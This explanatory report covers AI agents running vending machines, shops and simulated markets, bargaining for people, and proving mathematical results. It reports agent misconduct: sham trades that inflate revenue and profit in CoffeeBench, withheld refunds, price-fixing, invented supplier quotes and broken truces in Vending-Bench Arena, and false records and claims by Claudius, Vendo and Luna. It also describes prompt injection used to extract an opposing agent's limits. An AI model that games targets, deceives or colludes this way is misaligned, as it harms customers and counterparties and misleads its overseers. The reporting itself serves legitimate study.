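None of these experiments moved real goods. Long and colleagues note that most uses of language models in supply chains so far have been narrow, such as forecasting demand or advising on when to restock. Baek and colleagues write that in ordinary inventory management, a formula recommends an order and a human expert accepts, adjusts or overrides it. The supply-chain researcher Song makes a modest version of the argument in Duke Fuqua's *The Rise of Supply Chains That Adapt*. Song expects AI to take over more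 of the routine analysis and coordination, while managers investigate anomalies and decide when to overrule a recommendation.

Baek and colleagues tested whether keeping a person in that position helps. They had 69 participants manage stock for three products with real demand data, each under a different arrangement. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves scored 0.534. When the AI placed the orders and participants could only guide it every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the AI's score of 0.482 on its own. People helped most when the AI had missed something, such as a shipment that was never going to arrive.

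Those participants handled one product at a time. A retailer with 50,000 products can't give every order that much attention, so its staff would have to choose which of the AI's recommendations to check. They could choose well only if the AI's mistakes were visible enough.

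## AI agents put in charge of small businesses

In the Beer Game, an agent only decides how much to order. A shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, choose products, set prices and deal with customers who want a discount. Since early 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has given language models this wider job, first in a simulation, then in office vending machines, and since April 2026 in a shop in the city. These experiments test step 3 more directly than any measure of software skill. They also show how often people still have to catch an agent's mistakes, which matters for step 4.

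### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to run. The agent searches the web for popular products and emails wholesalers, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, stocks the machine, collects the cash and changes prices on the first agent's instructions.

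A formula determines what customers buy. Suppose the agent buys a drink for $1 a unit and sells six a day at the reference price of $2, and the price elasticity is 2. Raising the price by 25%, to $2.50, cuts sales by 50%, to three a day, and daily profit falls from $6 to $4.50. The weather, the day of the week and the variety of products also affect sales.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus the cost price of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person who had never seen the task played it once, for five hours.

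| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

The best model beat the person on average, but in one of its runs it sold nothing. Most of the failures began when the agent sent its helper to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. It did this on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's email, but the goods came later in the day. The helper reported an error, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

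In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged a $2 fee, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini started typing its commands in the wrong format and got nothing done for about 1,300 messages.

An agent's sales seem to have stopped because of a single false assumption that it never went back to check, more than because of limited memory. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they looked up. But the day on which an agent's memory filled up hardly correlated with the day on which its sales stopped (r = 0.17), and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

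Vending-Bench 2, a later version, lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. By July, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182 over five runs. The rise hasn't been steady, as Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7.

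Whether these scores are good depends on which human they are compared with. The one person who played the original game finished with $844. For the new version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, more than five times Opus 5's balance. Few real shopkeepers would come close to that figure.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

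In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same job with real goods. For about a month, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack, the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent that they were doing so.

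The shop lost money. Anthropic's staff asked for tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius bought a large batch and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers persuaded it to issue discount codes, then to apply the discounts to old quotes, and then to give items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also failed to take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, replying that it would bear the request in mind.

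Some of Claudius's errors were hallucinations. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On March 31 it described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee it had made up. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or exactly why it ended.

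### Better models and more procedure

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the second phase describes a much better business, in which weekly losses became rare. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order.

The changes were made at the same time, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the improvement. Anthropic credits much of it to a rule that Claudius must research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

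Adding a manager worked less well. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius.

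People still caught the worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to see every purchase before it went through.

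The customers had also changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so it handed the agents to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Futurism reports that the agents started there with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these decisions ruined the business. The reporters were trying to break it, and ordinary office workers would presumably try less hard. Still, the agents aren't ready to run a shop for the public if they make money only when customers go easy on them.

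A later trial suggests that agents have become harder to trick. In 2026 about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time.

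### A shop and a café

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of it. Andon Market opened in mid-April 2026, selling tea, chocolate, stationery, books and tungsten cubes. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, and it recruited two full-time workers. Early on, it ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

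A Sherwood News reporter interviewed Luna by phone a few weeks after the shop opened (*We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*). Luna called cash flow "tight but manageable" and said it aimed for an average margin in the mid-30s. One product, a tungsten cube, costs the shop $162 and sells for $225, a margin of 28%. If running costs were $20,000 a month, a shop with a 35% margin would have to sell about $57,000 of goods a month to break even. If it sold only cubes, it would have to sell about 317 a month.

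These statements come from the agent itself, so they are weak evidence of how the business is doing. In the same interview, Luna admitted that the shop's voice agent had promised customers return calls, although it can't make outgoing calls. The reporter was among those who never got a call back. Luna had also kept reordering bottled water without checking whether the shop needed it, until someone at Andon Labs told it to reconsider.

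According to Luna's statements to Sherwood News, the board must approve large purchases and any changes to opening hours or policy, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers. Andon Labs also formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement. In terms of step 5, the owners have delegated running the shop day to day and kept control of the commitments that would be hardest to undo.

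An agent called Mona runs the company's café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor and mentions one event on which Mona lost money in return for publicity. Neither fact shows whether the café makes a profit. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI agents do better with simpler businesses. He doesn't think humans could run a vending machine much better than AI, which is hard to reconcile with his own company's $63,000 estimate for the simulated one. He put full replacement roughly two years away at a company like Walmart and five years away in health care. Those dates look like guesses, because running one vending machine or shop doesn't show how an agent would handle thousands at once.

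### Six firms in a coffee market

Nobody can rerun Andon Market's first month under Luna with a different model, but simulations allow that comparison. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents as suppliers and business customers. Its market has two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each starting with $7,000 in cash. For 90 simulated days the firms negotiate, trade on credit and try to maximise their own net income. Beans go stale, bad weather cuts the harvest, and a festival quadruples demand. The model under test runs one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

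The table gives averages over three runs. The rule-based roaster follows a fixed program and uses no language model.

| Roaster | Net income | Gross margin | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% | $156 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% | $34 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% | $60 |
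| Rule-based roaster | $3,163 | 34% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% | $38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% | $20 |

The gap between the top two models is well within the variation between runs, but both are far ahead of the rest. Three of the eight models earned less than the fixed program, though the program's results varied a lot. Opus 5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run as Sonnet 5.5 but earned about a third as much.

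Sonnet made its money partly by bargaining. On average, it offered farmers 15% less than they asked, compared with 2–9% less for the other models, and it paid about $4 a kilogram while others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this mostly moved money from the farms to the roaster. The bargaining worked because each farmer had only two roasters to sell to. Astra relied more on automation, writing a program that accepted good offers, paid bills and listed unsold stock. Even the best model earned only about half of the researchers' optimistic estimate of what a roaster could earn.

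### Profit targets and false accounts

In these runs the agents maximised net income, and the researchers saw no misconduct. The researchers then ran 30-day games in which both roasters had to reach $20,000 in revenue or lose their position. They told the agents that only revenue counted and left the method to them. Astra ran one roaster, and four models took turns running the other.

On the first day, Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would book $30,000 in revenue without gaining anything. Sonnet 5.5 declined, saying the swap had "no real economic substance". A second Astra agent agreed to the swap in all three runs.

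In other games, where the target was $8,000 in net income, the agents took advantage of how the accounts treated stock. Each roaster charged the other $12,000 for a kilogram of green coffee that had cost about $7. Each sale immediately counted as an $11,993 profit, while the kilogram each roaster bought stayed on its books as stock worth $12,000. One roaster turned away real orders from both retailers to avoid using up that kilogram.

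The table shows the number of runs, out of three, in which the roasters made such inflated trades. "Revaluation" means the simulation marks stock down to market value at the end.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
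| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation removed most of the inflated trades, but the two Astra agents responded by no longer selling their speciality coffee to retailers and trading it with each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. Adding a single sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or banning fraud, worked better. It ended the inflated trades, and the agents pursued the target legally, such as by selling below cost. Three runs per pairing can't establish how often any of this would happen, and Astra was always the other roaster. But the results suggest that a firm should worry about how it words an agent's targets as well as which model it buys.

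Vending-Bench also instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In its competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". The model also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

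In July 2026 three newer models competed. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then charged $2.14 itself. This cut its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but made it the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 went further, inventing competitors' quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and breaking 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Claude paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It wrote at one point that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

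Misconduct hasn't been a reliable way to win, however. In the July round, Sol broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 but finished ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. Distill Intelligence notes that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs but did poorly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models behave badly when their training has rewarded it, and that they find ways to justify it to themselves. If so, better instructions may only partly solve the problem.

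### From simulated profit to real profit

In early 2025, simulated profit was a poor guide to real profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its starting money on average in Vending-Bench, but within months the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money running a shop in a real office. The simulated customers couldn't ask for discounts, and granting them was one of the model's main mistakes in the office. Vending-Bench 2 closed part of the gap between simulation and reality by adding difficult suppliers and refund demands.

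Profit also depends on the competition. Opus 5 made $11,182 with a market to itself and about $7,000 against two rivals. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 mostly older models bid against one another for limited stock and resold it, and only a few consistently increased their capital. Unlike an office vending machine, which has a small market almost to itself, a shop on a city street competes with nearby shops and online sellers.

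Part of a high score in a simulation may also come from behaviour that would harm a real business. Refusing a refund saves money in the simulation, but a real customer might dispute the charge or stop coming, and a real business can be prosecuted for price-fixing. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded, and it also scores separate parts of the operation. Researchers could check whether any such score predicts real profit by giving several models similar real shops to run, then comparing the models' ranking by profit with their ranking in the simulation.

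Even then, the profit would have to cover the wages of the people who step in when something goes wrong. Opus 5's record score amounts to a profit of about $29 a day, so two hours of human help a day at $15 an hour would turn it into a loss.

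## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

In the simulated coffee market, most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's gains from bargaining came from the farmers' losses, so one side's profit is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. Bargaining is a hard test of step 3 because the other party has its own interests and hides the worst terms it would accept. It is also relevant to step 4 because people who get a poor deal seldom see it as an error.

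### Measuring a bargain

In December 2025 an AI agent sold an Anthropic employee's broken folding bike for $65. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The $50 between these walk-away prices is the surplus, their total gain from the trade, and the sale price determines how they split it.

| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
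| Sale at $65 | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Sale at $38 | $8 | $42 | $50 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In a parallel run of the experiment, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Winning a large share of the surplus doesn't help much if the agent loses too many deals. Suppose each bike sale would create $50 of surplus. A tough agent that wins 70% of it but closes only half its deals gains an average of $17.50 per bike it tries to sell. A gentler agent that wins 50% and closes 80% of its deals gains $20.

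When a contract covers more than price, the two sides can increase the total surplus. Suppose the toy chain offers to pay on delivery instead of 60 days later. This costs the chain $1,000 in interest but is worth $3,000 to a supplier that is short of cash. If the supplier cuts its price by $2,000 in return, each side gains $1,000. Negotiation researchers call increasing the surplus "creating value" and taking a bigger share of it "claiming value."

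### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold goods on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers and haggled on Slack without asking the employees for approval. More than 500 items were on offer, including a bike, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

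Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. Every agent in the real market and in one of the others used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
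| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is even | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a buyer or a seller. The participants didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

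This weakens the part of step 4 that relies on catching errors, since customers who can't tell they got a bad deal have no reason to complain or switch models. The setting was friendly, though. The agents bargained for colleagues who had volunteered, the goods were cheap, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive.

### What an agent doesn't know about its owner

One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The agent could predict the owner's taste well but had no information about what the owner already owned.

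Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used a more controlled market to measure how well agents knew their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee and their agent also ranked the same ten books, and the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to full agreement.

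Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners. Suppose, for example, that each agent ends up with one of two books. One agent always gets the book it chooses but judges its owner's taste correctly only 61% of the time, so its owner gets the book they prefer 61% of the time. A second agent judges correctly 90% of the time but gets its choice in only 80% of trades, so its owner gets the preferred book 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

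Someone who haggles badly over a bike gets a worse price, but the total gain from the trade is the same as long as the deal closes. Giving a book to a reader who values it less than another would reduces the total gain. An AI purchasing agent could cause a similar loss if nobody told it that the factory can cope with a late delivery but not with a substitute part.

### Why the model mattered more than the instructions

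Anthropic re-ran every trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. According to ifeng's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times story, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that the people they represented liked less, so that everyone would get one.

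In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay significantly less either.

The likely reason is that telling an agent to bargain hard changes its tone more than its judgement. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Telling Haiku to be tough wouldn't have helped it work out what people would pay.

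Instructions can matter much more when they set the strategy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models created more value, but the level of patience set in each agent's prompt had the biggest influence on how the two sides split it, accounting for 90% of the variation the analysis could explain.

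The economist Ariel Rubinstein's classic bargaining model shows why patience is so powerful. Two sides take turns making offers, and every round of delay makes a deal worth less to them. If a deal keeps a fraction a of its value each round for the side that makes the first offer, and a fraction b for the other side, the first side should get this share of the surplus:

(1 − b)/(1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If b falls to 0.8 because the other side is in more of a hurry, the first side gets 71%. Rubinstein's model assumes that both sides know these numbers, but the agents in the experiment had private information, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.

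A human negotiator's patience depends partly on how much they lose by waiting. An owner can make an agent more patient just by changing a line in its prompt. The advantage of having a more patient agent should shrink once both sides do this, since the first side gets 51% when a and b are both 0.95. The two agents may then take longer to agree, and their owners still bear the losses from the delay.

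### A competition with 120,000 negotiations

In an earlier experiment, every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so only the instructions could make a difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair negotiations covered only price, while the lease and job negotiations covered several issues on which the agents could trade concessions.

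The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant effect |
| Own gain once there is a deal | Smaller | Larger |
| Value created once there is a deal | No significant effect | Less |

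Across all the lease and job negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents earned more because they closed many more deals. This is only a correlation, because the people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers raise or lower each trait in small steps and hold it steady across many negotiations.

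Some entrants used tactics that would make no sense against a person. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means planting commands in a message so that the other agent obeys them as if they came from its owner. This made its opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. If an opponent then proposed anything worse, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question popularised by the former FBI negotiator Chris Voss. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, which ruined its overall ranking.

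The best agent overall had instructions to prepare at length before negotiating. It wrote out its goals, the value of each issue, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, and it had safeguards to keep these notes from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

The prompt injector lost because the scoring counted opponents' opinions of it. In a one-time purchase, neither side would face that penalty, so the buyer can't count on the supplier to avoid prompt injection and needs an agent that resists it. The injector's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

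### What newer models have changed

GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so its successors may well bargain differently. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, and that the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's.

Larger models still failed to turn a stronger bargaining position into a better price, at least in 2025. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with a poor alternative and a deadline. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), three of four models produced the same median price in both situations. With the fourth, the strong seller got about $226,000 and the weak one got $235,000. Deals also tended to land at either end of the possible price range, so one side took nearly all the surplus.

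Sonnet 5.5's success against coffee farmers who had few other buyers suggests that newer models may be better at using a strong bargaining position. But a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict which model gets the larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that Alibaba's top Qwen model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models. When models from different companies negotiated, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm therefore can't choose a negotiator from a general ranking of models, and may need different models for buying and selling.

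### Walmart's small suppliers

Firms began automating negotiations before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2021) reports that the start-up Pactum was using a chatbot to negotiate contracts for Walmart and other large companies. The early results show that automated bargaining can be profitable, but they predate today's language models and so can't show how well those models bargain.

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, hiring enough buyers to negotiate with those suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. A buyer who saves 1.5% on a $50,000 contract saves $750, which pays for only a few days of work.

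The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts. According to Harvard Business Review results quoted by ProcureCon, a conference for purchasing managers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got 35 more days to pay. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that Pactum itself puts the average saving at 3%.

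The lower figure is the better guide, but it often compares the chatbot's results with terms that nobody had negotiated. A contract that a skilled buyer had already negotiated would be harder to improve. The savings also count only Walmart's gains. A supplier that borrows at 10% a year loses about 1% of the contract's value by waiting 35 more days to be paid, while Walmart gains only half that if it borrows at 5%. Unless the supplier got something valuable in return, the longer wait left the two companies worse off overall. Still, Fox Business reports that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

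Walmart later extended the system to transport rates and some goods for resale. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes the same pattern at other companies, most of which start with simple, repeatable purchases such as packaging. Firms can most easily compare offers and tell whether the agent did well on purchases of this kind.

### What changes in a large contract

Feedback on a large contract can be even slower than on the toy buyer's Christmas order, since a five-year contract for engine parts might take five years to score. Much of the contract's value also depends on how the two firms treat each other when a shipment is late or one needs a favour. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, so they don't know whether warmth would help more or less among agents that remember past dealings.

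Current agents may be poorly suited to such relationships. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Agents that know each other well can also collude, as some of the vending-machine agents did when they fixed prices.

Enforcement was hardly an issue in Project Deal because buyers and sellers worked together, and a seller who backed out would have had to face the buyer at work. Agents also made things up. One mentioned moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to the model playing the role of a human. If an agent invented a delivery date while negotiating a supply contract, the result could be a lawsuit.

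Nearly every US state has a law under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviews it, so Anthropic's April 2026 statement that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is a little too strong for the United States. Cases are harder when an agent exceeds its instructions or the other side's agent tricks it. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers push for a client while still respecting the other party. According to ifeng, the company has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, and is weighing how often an agent should check with its user. Anthropic let the agents in Project Deal close sales without approval, but it doesn't recommend this outside an experiment.

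A stronger model would probably make a smaller percentage difference in a large contract than in an office market, because big buyers know the market price and can invite rival bids, which leaves less to haggle over. But even 1% of a $10 million contract is $100,000, far more than it costs to run the best model. Large firms will therefore buy the best negotiating model they can get, and the losses are more likely to fall on consumers and small suppliers.

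Some users may knowingly accept a slightly worse price to avoid an afternoon of haggling. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. Vaccaro told the Financial Times, according to ifeng, that capable agents could give expert help to people who could never afford a negotiator, but could also increase inequality if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

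People can make that trade sensibly only if they know how much the weaker agent costs them, and the participants in Project Deal couldn't tell. A small supplier could find out by giving two models the same brief and having each negotiate many times with a simulated buyer. The test would be only as accurate as the simulated buyer, and the supplier knows much less than Walmart does about how Walmart bargains.

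## AI doing research in mathematics and inside AI companies

A mathematician can find out whether a proof is correct, whereas a small supplier can't easily tell whether its agent struck a good deal. Mathematics therefore provides the best case for extrapolating current AI progress. In 2026 AI systems settled questions that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed many of the answers.

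This is very strong evidence for step 1. Its implications for step 3 are less clear, because finding a proof is a different job from directing research. The best place to study AI directing research is inside the AI companies, which now use their models to help build the next ones.

### A conjecture from 1991

When a ring-shaped ripple closes in on its centre, the water there rises sharply for an instant and then falls back. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is that waves in general can focus extremely strongly, but only briefly, as this ripple does. The focusing at a typical moment would therefore be far weaker than in the worst case.

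*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises later progress on the local smoothing conjecture. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The conjecture implies another, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which settles Kakeya in every dimension too. The key to the proof was an auxiliary partial differential equation that nobody had used before. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

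Sogge posed the problem, and 35 years of work by other mathematicians had shown that it mattered. The model searched for a solution, and Lean checked it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and for the last step OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups that would work out what the new results mean.

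### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the proof. This makes Lean far more dependable than a tired human referee, but it can only check a proof against the formal statement somebody gave it.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a correct proof of the resulting statement, which is trivial (4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on). A person who knows the subject therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is usually much quicker than checking the proof.

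It also matters how much of a result the Lean version covers. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the idea that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, and a reader needs the papers as well as the Lean proof for that part.

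### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's largest release came on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and special cases of another 27%. One result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* is that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours.

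About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other results or their companions and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that cost at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

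Fully solving 63% of 372 problems gives about 234 solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 attempts. That success rate would be far too low in most jobs, but it is workable in mathematics because a checker can reject the failures before anyone relies on them, so they waste only computing time. OpenAI also didn't need to know in advance which problems could be solved, since it could try them all.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

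Research on AI models falls between mathematics and management in how easily its results can be checked. A researcher can quickly measure whether a change makes a small model train faster. It is harder to know whether the same change will help a model that costs a thousand times as much, and harder still to know whether a whole line of research deserves next year's budget.

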